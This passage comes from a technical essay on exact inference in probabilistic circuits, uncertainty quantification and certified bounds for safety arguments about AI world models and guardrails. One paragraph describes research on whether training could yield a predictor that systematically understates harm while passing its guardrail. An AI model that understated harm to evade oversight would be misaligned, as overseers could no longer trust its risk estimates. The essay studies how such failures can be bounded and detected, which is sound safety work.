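This is wrong because both modes can produce both states, and adding their contributions gives 0.328 for "only the first light on" against 0.258 for the other. *Determinism* rules out this overlap by requiring that, for any complete state, at most one input of each sum node is non-zero. A deterministic circuit for the same two lights splits on whether the first is on (0.55) or off (0.45), and has a separate leaf for the second light in each case. Taking the maximum then gives the right answer.

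Some safety questions require both maximizing and summing. After an accident, an investigator might want the most likely setting of ten switches, summed over everything else that could have varied. According to *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021), a stronger form of determinism makes this easy, but only for the set of switches the circuit was designed for.

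Probabilities of events other than boxes can also be computed exactly. If one circuit represents a distribution and another represents a logical condition, such as "at least three of these valves are open", multiplying them leaves only the states that meet the condition, and the total of the product is the event's probability. This works efficiently if both circuits split up the variables in the same way, a property known as structured decomposability. But no general method gives the exact probability of an event such as "the sum of these two temperatures exceeds 6", so one would have to cover that region with boxes and accept upper and lower bounds.

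Each condition can make circuits larger. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes the tradeoff between size and easy queries for logical circuits, which are related to those ProbLog compiles from rules. If a circuit is decomposable, it is easy to decide whether its formula has any solution. If it is also deterministic and smooth, counting the solutions is easy too, but some formulas with small decomposable circuits need exponentially large ones if the circuits must also be deterministic.

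### Why neural density models cannot do the same

A neural density model is a network that represents a probability distribution, and most kinds make one or two queries easy. An autoregressive model predicts each variable from the ones before it, as language models do with words, so the density of a complete state is a product of its predictions. A normalizing flow turns simple random numbers into data through invertible steps. The density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

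$$\log p(y) = \log p_0\big(f^{-1}(y)\big) - \log \left|\det J(y)\right|$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of the simple numbers, *f* is the flow, and the last term measures how much *f* stretches space around *y*. For example, if *f* doubles a single number, it halves the density.

(A probabilistic program can be part of a flow. Silvestri, Fertig and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded-Model Flows*, convert each random draw in a program into an invertible transformation of a standard normal number. A trainable gate blends that transformation with one that changes nothing, so training can switch off lines that the data contradict.)

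The table shows what current algorithms can do with each kind of model. "Sampled" means people have to estimate the answer from random draws or a similar approximation.

| Model | Density of a complete state | Marginal | Conditional | Probability of an event | Most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact | Exact for the first variables in the model's order, otherwise sampled | Exact for the next variable given all earlier ones, otherwise sampled | Sampled | Search without a guarantee |
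| Normalizing flow | Exact | Sampled | Exact up to an unknown constant, otherwise sampled | Sampled; bounded if the network is small | Search without a guarantee |
| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound, itself estimated by sampling | As for the density | Sampled | Sampled; bounded if the decoder is small | Search without a guarantee |
| Diffusion | Numerical integration, or an estimated bound | Sampled | Sampled | Sampled | Search without a guarantee |
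| Smooth, decomposable circuit | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact for boxes and for logical conditions with a matching structure | Exact if the circuit is also deterministic |

*Time-dependent density estimation using binary classifiers* (2025) notes that getting the log density from a diffusion model requires a computationally intensive integration. Peharz adds that the approximate marginals and conditionals of diffusion models can be hard to validate.

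One construction explains why an exact density doesn't help much with the other columns. Take any logical formula with *n* variables. An autoregressive model tosses *n* fair coins to set them, and then a network sets one last variable to 1 if the formula is true and to 0 if it isn't. The density of a complete state is easy to compute, since it is $2^{-n}$ if the last variable is correct and 0 otherwise. But the marginal probability that the last variable equals 1 is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, so a fast exact method for marginals would count the solutions of any formula. Similarly, fixing the last variable at 1 and finding the most likely state of the others would find a solution. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) shows, more generally, that computing exact marginals is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as such counting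 problems, and that finding the most likely state is NP-hard.

The same construction works for a normalizing flow. The flow leaves *n* standard normal variables unchanged, and each counts as true if it is positive. It adds a large constant to one more normal variable whenever the formula is true. This shift preserves volume, so the density can still be computed exactly, but the probability that the last variable is large is again the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, apart from a negligible error. A variational autoencoder's decoder can compute the formula from its latent variables in the same way.

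Sampling can roughly estimate the share of combinations that satisfy a formula, but it could not distinguish a formula with no solutions from one with a single solution among $2^{50}$ combinations. A safety argument about rare events may depend on that distinction. Circuits don't remove the difficulty, because a circuit for a hard formula may be too large to build.

### How much accuracy circuits lose

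Researchers compare density models by the probability they assign to unseen data. For images, the usual measure is bits per dimension, the average number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each number in the image. Lower is better, and raw pixel values take 8 bits each.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, made circuits much larger than before by changing how sum nodes connect. A layer in which each of *h* sum nodes takes all *h* nodes below as inputs needs $h^2$ weights. Their method replaces this dense layer with two sparse ones that together need only about $2h^{3/2}$. Their largest image circuit has 16,384 hidden states, the alternatives that each group of sum nodes can mix. The table gives results in bits per dimension on two sets of shrunken photographs, ImageNet32 and ImageNet64.

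| Model | Kind | ImageNet32 | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPC | Circuit | 5.08 | 5.05 |
| Monarch | Circuit | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| RealNVP | Flow | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow | Flow | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| VDM | Diffusion | 3.72 | 3.40 |

An ImageNet32 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 0.9 bits per number between the best circuit and the diffusion model is about 2,765 bits per image. The diffusion model typically assigns a test photograph about $2^{2765}$ times the probability that the circuit does. The neural models in the table date from 2021 or earlier, so they aren't a demanding standard.

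The image circuits also model only patches of an image. Zhang and colleagues cut each image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and score each patch separately, so a query about two patches would treat them as unrelated. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) splits each ImageNet32 image into four patches of 16 by 16 pixels and doesn't link them either. Its model reaches 4.64 bits with only 512 hidden states, which nearly matches the accuracy of the Monarch circuit.

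Results are more favourable for text, at least for single characters. The Monarch circuit for Text8, a benchmark with 27 symbols (the letters and the space), is a hidden Markov model with 524,288 hidden states. It has roughly 760 million transition weights, compared with 275 billion in a dense version.

| Model | Kind | Bits per character | Seconds to generate 256 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse circuit | Circuit | 2.60 | Not reported |
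| Dense hidden Markov model | Circuit | 1.69 | 0.006 |
| Monarch hidden Markov model | Circuit | 1.57 | 0.017 |
| Argmax coupling flow | Flow | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| D3PM | Diffusion | At most 1.61 | 3.60 |
| SEDD | Diffusion | At most 1.47 | Not reported |

On a billion-word dataset with a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces, the circuit falls much further behind. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next piece, is 190, while SEDD's is at most 40.

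Correia, Peharz and de Campos showed in 2020 how to convert a decision tree, a model people already use for tabular data, into a circuit. Each decision becomes a sum node whose weights are the shares of training cases that went each way, and each leaf gets a simple distribution over the input columns. Under certain conditions, the circuit makes the same predictions as the tree. It can also sum out a missing column and measure how unusual a new row is.

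### What small circuits cannot represent

Part of the loss comes from how a sum node links two groups of variables. If the node mixes *h* alternatives and the groups are independent within each one, the groups depend on each other only through the choice of alternative. That choice carries at most $\log_2 h$ bits, so the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much one reveals about the other, can't exceed $\log_2 h$ bits.

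Suppose a string of 11 random bits is followed by an exact copy of itself. A circuit that separates the original from the copy needs 2,048 alternatives, because the two halves share 11 bits of information. A circuit that first pairs each bit with its copy needs only two alternatives per pair. The arrangement of the variables matters as much as the circuit's size, but no arrangement will help if the data have strong dependencies across every possible split of the variables.

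Shao and Liu measured how close trained circuits come to the limit. They trained circuits with a tree of hidden variables on 16 by 16 patches from ImageNet32, doubling the number of hidden states from 16 up to 2,048. Each doubling raises the limit by one bit, but the measured information rose by only 0.23 bits on average. At 2,048 states, where the limit is 11 bits, the circuits captured 3.62 bits on average. A separate neural estimate put the information in the photographs at 8.37 bits or more. Closing the gap at 0.23 bits per doubling would take about twenty more doublings, or roughly a million times as many states.

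Training seems responsible for much of this. Shao and Liu prove that if all the hidden states start identical, the standard training methods keep them identical, and the circuit never learns any link between the groups. Better starting points help, but choosing the starting point and the tree more carefully improved the full-image score by only 0.011 bits per dimension.

Missing dependence matters for safety because it can make joint failures look too rare. If a circuit for the two pumps had no state for the cooling failure, it could match each pump's temperature perfectly and still give 0.00004 as the probability that both overheat. The calculation would be exact, but the probability would be about 60 times too low.

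Peharz points out that large enough circuits can approximate any density, but that some distributions with a compact graphical model need exponentially large circuits. Allowing a small error doesn't always help. Sampling from a circuit is easy, and samples from a circuit close to the uniform distribution over a formula's solutions would usually be solutions. A fast way to build such circuits for every formula would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

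One way to shrink circuits is to allow negative weights and square the result, which keeps it from going below zero. Suppose *x* and *y* are strings of *n* bits, and the probability of a pair is proportional to

$$\Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i\Big)^2$$

The expression in brackets has only *n* + 1 terms, each a product of a function of *x* and a function of *y*. Squaring it gives $(n+1)^2$ terms, which is 2,601 for *n* = 50. An ordinary mixture only adds its components, so each component must assign zero probability to every pair with exactly one shared 1. A mixture whose components keep *x* and *y* independent is known to need at least $(3/2)^n$ components, or more than 600 million for *n* = 50.

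The total of a squared sum, which the model needs in order to normalise its probabilities, is a sum over pairs of terms:

$$\sum_x \Big(\sum_i w_i f_i(x)\Big)^2 = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \sum_x f_i(x) f_j(x)$$

The inner sums are easy if every term splits up the variables in the same way. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) notes that this requirement can make a circuit less compact. Multiplying two circuits can also square the size, although Zhang and colleagues show how to do it with fewer connections. For two layers with *m* by *m* weights, their method uses about $2m^3$ connections instead of the obvious product's $m^4$ or so.

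Loconte and colleagues proved in 2024 that squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than ordinary ones, and in 2025 that the reverse can also happen. The theory has not yet led to better models of text. Zhang and colleagues ran the published code for squared circuits on Text8 and got 3.17 bits per character, the worst result in their comparison.

Networks with negative weights can also be useful as the system being tested. Some robustness proofs for classifiers depend on the classifier's average output under Gaussian input noise, which people usually estimate by sampling. Peharz reports that this average can be calculated exactly for a network with a decomposable structure but unrestricted weights.

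### Networks that set a circuit's weights

In a conditional circuit, a neural network takes an input, such as an image or the text so far, and outputs the weights and leaf parameters of a circuit over the quantities of interest. The network can have any design, because the conditions for exact queries apply only to the circuit.

*Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses circuits to predict several bytes of text together. A softmax layer sets the sum weights, so the result is a valid distribution whatever the network outputs. *Learning to Couple* (2026) uses circuits in diffusion language models, which fill in several missing words at once. If "San Francisco" and "New York" were equally likely, a model that chose each word separately would write "San York" a quarter of the time. A mixture with one component for each city avoids this.

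For any one input, the queries are still exact. But a safety argument usually covers many inputs, and the network determines how much the answers vary between them. Suppose a network reads the sound of the machine with the two warning lights and sets the weight *w* of the first mode. In the earlier example *w* was 0.3, and now a verifier has proved that it stays between 0.2 and 0.4 for every permitted sound. The probability that both lights are on is then

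$$0.18\,w + 0.24\,(1 - w) = 0.24 - 0.06\,w$$

which lies between 0.216 and 0.228. Plain interval arithmetic would treat *w* and 1 − *w* as unrelated and give a range from 0.180 to 0.264. The conditional probability varies more. The chance that the second light is on when the first is on was exactly 0.404 at *w* = 0.3, and is now somewhere between 0.36 and 0.46.

These ranges are narrow because a verifier could bound the network's output within a small range. Finding such a bound is the difficult step for a large network that reads images, as it was for the dashcam networks. The rest is easier because a verifier can treat the circuit as extra layers, as it did with the braking rule.

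### Circuits inside probabilistic programs

Several languages, including ProbLog and its neural extension, turn whole programs into circuits. Dice (2020) compiles programs with discrete random choices into binary decision diagrams, which Darwiche classes as a special case of tractable circuits. SPPL (2021) also accepts continuous variables and translates programs into sums and products of simple distributions. To keep inference exact, it disallows much of what Pyro allows. For example, a normal distribution's mean can't be another continuous random variable, which excludes the decoder of an ordinary variational autoencoder.

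Circuits can also replace one part of a program that is otherwise too complicated for exact answers. Attend, Infer, Repeat models an image as an unknown number of objects, each with a position, a size and an appearance. The original version used a variational autoencoder for the appearances, so inference had to handle thousands of latent variables. Peharz and his co-authors used circuits instead and summed out the appearances exactly, leaving only the few layout variables to an approximate guide. Inference converged faster and gave more stable results, although nobody certified the answers. A certified bound might be more realistic for such a program, because a verifier would need to divide up only the space of layouts.

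A circuit can even be the guide. *Approximate Bayesian Inference via Bitstring Representations* (2025) writes each latent number in binary and uses a deterministic circuit to give the probability of each bit given the earlier ones. If the number lies between 0 and 1, the first sum node's weights are the probabilities that it is below or above one half. People can then compute probabilities under the guide exactly, such as the probability that a latent number exceeds a threshold. As with any guide, these probabilities may still be far from those under the model's posterior.

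A safety argument can rely on a much simpler verifier when the model is a probabilistic circuit. A short program can check that the inputs of every product node concern different variables and that the inputs of every sum node concern the same ones. One or two passes through the circuit then compute the probability, even if the evidence is an image with 784 pixels. An ordinary circuit never subtracts, so it doesn't magnify rounding errors, and running the passes with interval arithmetic gives a certified bound on the answer. Circuits with negative weights can magnify them, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers can leave mostly rounding error.

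An exact calculation like this would sit near the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of verifiers, but a circuit with millions of learned weights would presumably rank no higher as a world model than any other black-box simulator. The circuit's density can warn that an input is unusual, but not always reliably, because learned models sometimes give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data.

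## The view that networks can stay if they report their own uncertainty

Many models can fit limited data equally well, so an exact answer from one of them may still be wrong. Some researchers would accept a neural network in the model if it came with a usable measure of how much uncertainty remains given the data. The safety argument could then rely on the worst case among the plausible explanations of the data instead of the explanation that training found.

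The coin program from earlier shows what such a measure adds. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed. With a uniform prior on the bias, the next toss lands heads with probability one half for either coin, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. But the probability of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000 for the tested coin and 1 in 11 for the untested one. The untested coin's higher probability comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of data. *Borch* (Belcher, Gudmundsson and Green, 2022) defines it as what a model does not know but in principle could.

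### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio makes the strongest case for this position in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He argues that ordinary training settles on one explanation of the data and ignores others that fit equally well, so the network is sometimes confidently wrong. He would instead keep a probability distribution over explanations. Each explanation could be a computer program whose prior probability halves with every extra bit of length. The data make nearly all of these programs implausible, but not the correct one. If no plausible program predicts that an action will cause major harm, the correct one doesn't either, so the action is safe. Before acting, an AI system would search for a plausible program that predicts major harm, and drop the action if it found one.

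Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned this argument into theorems about "theories", which are probability distributions over what the system observes. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm is 0.043, which is far too low if B or C is true. The paper's rule keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A and B but drops C, which would need a probability of at least 0.05. The bound on the risk is 0.3, the highest probability of harm under the theories kept. With α = 0.01, the rule also keeps C, and the bound is 0.9.

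If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true risk, however much data has arrived. The theorem allows the observations to depend on one another.

The proof uses the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior probability never increases on average. The chance that this posterior ever falls below a hundredth of its prior is therefore at most 1%, so the rule always keeps the true theory with at least 99% probability.

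The true theory must be on the list and have a prior above zero. The list can be infinite but must be countable. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so nobody knows how small α has to be. Under Bengio's length-based prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about $10^{-301}$, and a 99% guarantee needs an α of about $10^{-303}$. A rival theory with the same prior that assigns each observation half the probability the true theory does stays on the list for about 1,000 observations. A rival that differs from the true theory only in its predictions of harm may never be removed. The rule could then forbid harmless actions indefinitely, which the paper lists as an open problem.

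A simpler theorem covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability, which is B in the table. With enough data, B's figure is an upper bound on the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much is needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a small game. An agent chooses among ten actions, each with ten features that are present or absent. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, so there are 1,024 theories of what is on the list. A reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 moves. Before each move, a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk of explosion is too high.

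Across 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the plain average over theories. The theorem covers only very small values of α, because the true theory's prior is 1 in 1,024 and a 95% guarantee therefore needs an α below 0.00005.

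When a guardrail allowed a 10% risk per move, the agent often died even though the guardrail used the true theory. Twenty-five such moves carry a combined risk of 93%, so the limit on each action has to be much stricter than the risk people would accept overall.

### Learning the distribution over theories

These theorems assume that we can compute the posterior over theories, which is usually impossible to do exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a neural network that approximates the posterior to converge to it as the network grows or trains for longer. They point to generative flow networks, which build objects step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a causal graph. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior without anyone computing the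 normalizing integral.

Suppose engineers have recorded a valve's position and the pressure in a tank, and three causal graphs are possible:

- Neither affects the other (score 1).
- Opening the valve raises the pressure (score 3).
- High pressure opens the valve (score 3).

The last two have equal scores because, as Bengio notes, even unlimited observation without intervention can leave several causal graphs possible. The correct probabilities are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. A common training method also learns an estimate *Z* of the total score and reduces the gap between *Z* times a graph's probability and the graph's score. With *Z* = 7 and the correct probabilities, every gap is zero.

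Suppose the network almost never proposes the second graph. If *Z* = 4 and it gives the other two graphs probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the gap is zero for every graph it samples. Training the network on its own samples would therefore show no error, even though the missing graph is the one that makes opening the valve dangerous.

Bengio thinks the serious danger is that the system will miss theories. Including false theories mostly makes it too cautious, and further training can correct slightly wrong probabilities. He suggests sampling from a more exploratory distribution during training and making sure the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. The system would then miss only theories that humans have also missed. This seems a good safeguard against well-studied hazards, but a weaker one against hazards that nobody has described.

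Even if training converges, we cannot infer from that how far a given network is from the posterior. The mixed results that Laplante and colleagues and Amerio reported in 2026 concern posteriors over the parameters of a known simulator, which are presumably easier to learn than a posterior over theories of how the world works. The 2024 paper on the Bayesian oracle lists estimating the posterior efficiently and correcting for the estimator's errors among its open problems.

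In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether training could produce a network that systematically understates harm. Their predictor approximates the posterior probability of natural-language statements, given a fixed dataset. Most texts enter the dataset as records that somebody claimed something, so the predictor treats the claims as evidence, not fact. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. For example, if an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3.

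The paper's theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even with this guardrail. It assumes that few of the predictors training could start from are dangerous in this way, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It also assumes that training never rewards a prediction for its effects in the world. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it.

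The theorem measures danger using the posterior, which can differ from what would really happen. More computing power brings the network closer to the posterior, but bringing the posterior closer to the truth takes more data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data. Bengio's original argument was meant to protect against those mistakes too, by acting on the most cautious theory.

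### What the practical methods promise

Most practical methods attach uncertainty to a network's weights or outputs instead of to a list of theories. Turning the Pyro autoencoder's decoder into a Bayesian neural network, with random weights, takes a single changed line, in which `sample` replaces `param`:

```
w = sample("weight", Normal(zeros(20, 784), ones(20, 784)))
```

The guide then needs a matching draw for all 15,680 weights. If it treats them as independent normal variables, it has to store 31,360 numbers, a mean and a spread for each. Recording how every pair of weights varies together would take about 123 million more. Belcher and colleagues explain that Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't scale to large networks, so people generally use variational inference or a single best setting of the weights. In their language, a program can also treat only the last layers as random. The exact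 posterior gives well-calibrated probabilities on average if the prior and the network's design correctly describe how the data arise. This guarantee no longer holds with a variational guide, for the reasons shown in the example with the latent number *v*.

An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. This measure has no general guarantee of accuracy, because the networks may all make the same mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which two redundant components fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates. But a shared cause, such as glare that blinds two obstacle detectors at once, can make joint failures far more common than that.

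A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere, and somebody measures the function exactly at one input. With a common choice of smoothness, the standard deviation at distance *d* from the measurement is

$$\sigma(d) = \sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$$

where ℓ is the distance over which the function typically changes. With ℓ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 and almost 1 at a distance of 3, so it grows away from the data as one would want. It is correct if the function really is a draw from this prior. If the modeller wrongly chose ℓ = 10, the standard deviation at a distance of 3 would be only 0.29.

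Conformal prediction needs no prior and works with any network. The user measures the network's error on, say, 999 held-out cases and takes the 950th smallest error as a margin. If a new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The true value therefore lies within that margin of the network's prediction at least 95% of the time. A bad network makes the margin wider, but the guarantee still holds. The 95% is an average over cases, like expected coverage, and the guarantee no longer holds if conditions change.

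Another option is to use a set of distributions, called a credal set, and report the worst answer any of them gives. This bound holds if the true distribution is in the set. One way to choose the set from data is to keep every theory that passes the α test.

### Certifying a network with random weights

A network with random weights can still have a certified bound on the probability that it is safe. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by a single weight *w*, which is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The input may be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output must not exceed 1.5. For every *w* from 0 to 1.3, the output is at most 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. The weight falls in this range with probability 0.99865, so a network drawn at random is safe for every permitted input with probability at least 0.9986. The exact probability is about 0.99986, because any *w* up to about 1.364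 is safe. Certifying a second range, from 1.3 to 1.36, closes most of the gap.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply this to larger networks. Their algorithm samples values for the weights and puts a box around them. Bound propagation then checks whether every network in the box is safe for every permitted input. As in the box-cutting procedure of Li and colleagues, the total probability of the safe boxes is a certified lower bound on the probability that a sampled network is safe.

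They certified an aircraft collision-avoidance network with four inputs, nine outputs and one hidden layer of 512 neurons. For four safety properties, lower bounds on the probability of a safe network ranged from 0.970 to 0.9999, and each took between 26 seconds and 12 minutes to compute. Batten and colleagues later found an error in the released code's calculation of this probability, so the published figures may be wrong.

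The main difficulty is the number of weights. Boetius and colleagues point out that networks usually have vastly more weights than inputs, and Batten and colleagues show how quickly this weakens the bound. A box that extends three standard deviations either way holds 99.7% of the probability for one weight, but only about 7% for 1,000 independent weights. To hold 95% for a million weights, the box must extend about 5.5 standard deviations either way. Over such wide ranges, the bounds on the network's output become very loose.

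Batten and colleagues corrected the error in the older method, reran it, and compared it with their own method, which expands its boxes. Both methods used the same number of bound calculations. The table shows the average certified probability that a randomly drawn network classifies an image correctly despite small changes to its pixels. The weight counts are approximate.

| Network | Random weights | Largest change to each pixel | Wicker and colleagues | Batten and colleagues |
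|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| Small photographs, last 3 layers random | Not stated | 0 | 22.0% | 35.6% |

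These bounds are well short of what a safety argument would need. The largest digit network has no certificate, although it is also the least accurate, at 68%. A change of 0.001 is again too small for a typical camera to register. For the photographs the permitted change is zero, so the certificate covers only the unaltered picture. Most of the digit networks are also almost ordinary networks with fixed weights, because their weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001.

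All these figures concern a single draw of the weights. In practice, people usually average the outputs of many draws, and the average can be safe even when some of the draws are not. In the example with one weight, the exact average output is *x*, which never exceeds 1.1. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) bounds this average too, by dividing the space of possible weights into boxes and bounding the output in each. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates robustness by sampling, so its guarantees are only statistical.

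When a network is trained with variational inference, these certificates cover the guide's distribution of weights, not the true posterior. Variational inference tends to produce guides that are too narrow, so the true posterior in the one-weight example could plausibly have a standard deviation of 0.2, twice the guide's. The probability of an unsafe network would then be 3.5%, about 25 times the certified limit of 0.14%. The proof would still be correct for the guide, but the limit would not hold for the true posterior.

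Wicker and colleagues can also start from weights sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, but they then have to estimate the probability of each box from samples, so the result is no longer a strict bound. One could instead certify the worst case over a set of distributions. If the mean of *w* could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1, the guaranteed probability of a safe network would fall from 0.9986 to 0.977. One would still have to show that the true posterior belongs to that set, and a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.2 lies outside it.

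## Whether learned parts can be trusted outside their training data

A formal proof covers every input in its range, whether or not the training data included any like it. In the two-neuron example, the proof using boxes shows that *y* is at most 1.5 for every *z* from −3 to 3, including the stretch from 2 to 3, where there may be no training data. If *z* is standard normal, there is a 32% chance that none of 50 training examples has a *z* above 2.

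Suppose no training example has *z* above 2. Adding a third neuron, ReLU(*z* − 2), leaves the program's output unchanged for every *z* up to 2, so both versions fit the training data equally well. Beyond 2, the original's output stays at 1 while the other's rises by 1 for each unit of *z*. If the real process follows the second version, *y* exceeds 1.5 whenever *z* exceeds 2.5, which happens 0.6% of the time, but the certified probability for the original is zero.

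The training support is the region that the training data came from. Safety arguments are mostly about rare states, which are the most likely to lie outside it.

### ReLU networks far from their data

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and it is linear on each one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that nearly all ReLU classifiers assign near-certain confidence to their predictions far from the data.

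Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The points α*x* lie on a straight ray. There are finitely many regions and all of them are convex, so the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the network's score for each class *k* is a straight line in α:

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The gap between the score with the largest slope and the other scores grows without limit. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

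For example, suppose two classes have scores of 0.3α + 2 and 0.5α + 1. At α = 1 the first class gets a probability of 69%. At α = 5 each gets 50%, and at α = 50 the second gets 99.99%, even though there may be no data near that point.

Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every *x*, and for any ε above zero, scaling *x* by some α gives one class a probability of at least 1 − ε. The only condition is that no region gives two classes identical slopes $v_k$, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. "Almost every" excludes the few directions in which the steepest lines tie. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only means that *x* must be scaled further to reach the same probability.

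Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to image classifiers. A decoder with a normal latent variable has no such bound on its input. It usually has no softmax either, so far from the origin its output (or the input to its final sigmoid) generally grows linearly. In the two-neuron program the slopes of 1 and −1 cancel. If training had produced −0.9 instead, *y* would be 1 + 0.1*z* for positive *z* and would exceed 1.5 once *z* passed 5. A verifier would find this, because it analyses the trained network, but it can't determine whether the real process is also linear there.

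### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

One safeguard is to train a density model on the same data and reject any input to which it gives a low density, but this can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to encode unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers from a set called SVHN. Fewer bits mean higher density, so a typical house number had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Autoregressive models and variational autoencoders behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher density.

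Better models still do this eight years later. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained continuous normalizing flows with flow matching, a newer technique, and compared several ways of detecting unfamiliar images. The table shows the probability that each detection method rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, where guessing would score 0.5.

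| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Five-model ensemble | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.449 | 0.986 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
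| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.736 | 0.996 |

A normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave an image of a house number a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image about nine times in ten. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) reports the same failure in models of speech. The effect seems to be much rarer in tabular data, which is the premise of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

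Researchers disagree about why Glow gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. The 2018 paper pointed to variance, because house numbers vary less than the photographs and so sit closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested this explanation by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The noise barely changed their pixel variance, which rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027 and stayed well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, but Glow then gave them a lower likelihood than the photographs.

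Lu and colleagues propose a broader pattern in which trained networks give higher density to simpler images. Flows, autoregressive models and a diffusion model all ranked smooth, uncluttered CIFAR-10 images above busy ones. The researchers then retrained three models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. The new rankings still correlated with the old ones at 0.80 to 1.00, even though the simple images ranked highest were absent from the new training data. Two of the three models kept most of the ranking after training on a single complex image. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why simpler images get higher density.

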